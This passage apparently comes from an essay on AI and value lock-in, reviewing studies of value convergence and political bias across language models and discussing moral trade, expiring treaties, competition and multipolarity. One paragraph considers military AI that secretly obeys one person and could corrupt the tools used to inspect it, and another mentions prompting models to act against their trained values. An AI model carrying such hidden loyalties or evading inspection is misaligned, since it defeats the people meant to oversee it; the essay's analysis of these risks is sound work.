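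Two studies from 2026 found even stronger convergence. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten frontier models, including American ones, responded to 3,000 real-world dilemmas. The value scores of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while those of 47 human participants varied substantially. Scores for a few broad values can match this closely even when two models disagree about many individual dilemmas, so the result may exaggerate how similar the models are. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that most frontier models clustered around one profile at the edge of the human range. On its measure of distance, closed models averaged 87 percent above the human baseline and open models 43 percent above. Open models may thus be closer to ordinary people's values, though not necessarily more different from each other.

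Research has found clear political differences between models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model in a new conversation how favourable its description was. American models answering in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more positive about many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

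Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values more than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's model was more internationally oriented than Baidu's. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were ideologically similar to Grok. These models are two years old. If the pattern still holds, adding another American company may bring less political variety than having a Chinese competitor.

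Other recent work also found differences between models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the values behind frontier models' and physicians' clinical decisions and found no evidence that the models were less diverse. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used prompts to push one frontier model from each of six developers to act against its trained values. The models differed in how far they gave way and in the kind of response they gave.

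These studies conflict partly because they differ on what counts as too much agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the apparent excess can almost disappear if researchers choose a different baseline for independence or a different set of models and questions. The studies also examine different topics, and models seem to agree more about broad values that nearly everyone endorses than about political questions that divide their makers. Political differences probably matter more for lock-in, because they concern who should hold power.

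Even a diverse set of models may not give any one person much variety. A patient gets advice from whichever model their clinic uses, and a whole country might rely on one supplier.

### Keeping change possible

Through moral trade, actors with different values can each give up something they care little about in return for something they care about more. Suppose A cares most about animals and B about ancient forests. If B bans factory farming, A gains 10 units of value and B loses 3, each measured by its own standards. If A protects its forests, B gains 8 and A loses 2. Together, these changes leave A with a net gain of 8 and B with a net gain of 5. MacAskill points out that any form of dictatorship would lose these benefits.

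Trade gives actors a reason to tolerate each other's differences, but it has limits. One actor could extort another by threatening to build farms that treat animals cruelly, just to be paid to close them. Animals and powerless people also have no part in the bargaining. The actors might make their bargain permanent, which would preserve today's compromise instead of leaving room for better values.

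A government that lets people leave has to treat them well enough to keep their work and taxes. Advanced AI could weaken this pressure, because a state that gets its income from machines loses little when people go. People could still protect themselves by leaving if another society would take them in.

A treaty that ends unless its members renew it gives later governments a chance to correct mistakes. But those who benefit from it may make it permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, as the United States and other nuclear powers wanted.

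An end date also makes an agreement harder to keep, because governments that expect it to lapse have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. They could reduce this problem by holding renewal talks years before it ends.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system. These could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so their owner could outgrow everyone else without fighting. If ownership claims expired after a few decades, the lead would be less likely to become permanent, but someone would have to be strong enough to enforce the rule.

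Courts, independent auditors or middle powers could check whether a leader's military AI obeys the law or secretly obeys one person. They would have to do this while the leader still needed their cooperation. They would also need AI tools that the leader didn't control, or the same hidden loyalty could affect both the military AI and the tools used to inspect it.

### When competition narrows the choice

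Competition has often driven change, which is one reason MacAskill worries about a world without it. But competition can also force rivals to become alike. Two countries might both prefer to develop AI slowly, leave some work to humans or spend more on art, and still give these up because each fears falling behind.

Suppose one country's values reduce its economic growth rate by a tenth, so that it grows by 9 percent a year while its rival grows by 10 percent. If the two economies start equal, the first will be 63 percent the size of the second after 50 years. If AI raises the rates to 90 and 100 percent, the first will fall to 60 percent in ten years. Faster growth can therefore make a country whose values slow its growth fall behind much sooner. After a few decades, both countries might have new technology and new leaders every year but be unable to choose any goal except outcompeting the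 other.

Defence dominance would relieve this pressure, since a country that nobody can conquer can grow more slowly and still keep its own values. But it would also protect dictatorships from outside challenge, so only a society's own institutions could keep its values open to change.

### Are two or three poles enough?

People who think a few poles are enough can point to diminishing returns. If each actor independently has a 50 percent chance of staying open, the chance that at least one does is 50 percent with one actor, 75 percent with two, 88 percent with three and 94 percent with four. Each additional actor raises that chance by less than the one before and makes arms control and misuse prevention harder. This is a reasonable case for two or three poles if they have different political systems and can't easily conquer each other.

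Buyl and colleagues want regulators to prevent oligopolies as well as monopolies in language models, and suggest that governments support local models that reflect their own cultures. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs many competing viewpoints. Even if two or three suppliers disagreed strongly with each other, they would leave out most of the world's political and religious traditions.

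Bostrom points out that a singleton can contain enormous variety below the highest level, so the number of poles may not be decisive. A world government with free elections and real local autonomy could be more open than two dictatorships. But if that government later began to suppress variety, no outside power could stop it.

The number of actors needed also depends on the danger. Two or three poles may be enough to stop a conqueror from imposing one set of values on everyone, but public debate needs many more voices. Those voices don't all have to come from poles, since people can adapt open-weight models to their own language, religion or politics. This would keep more variety in everyday life, though the owners of the strongest AI could still decide how much to tolerate.
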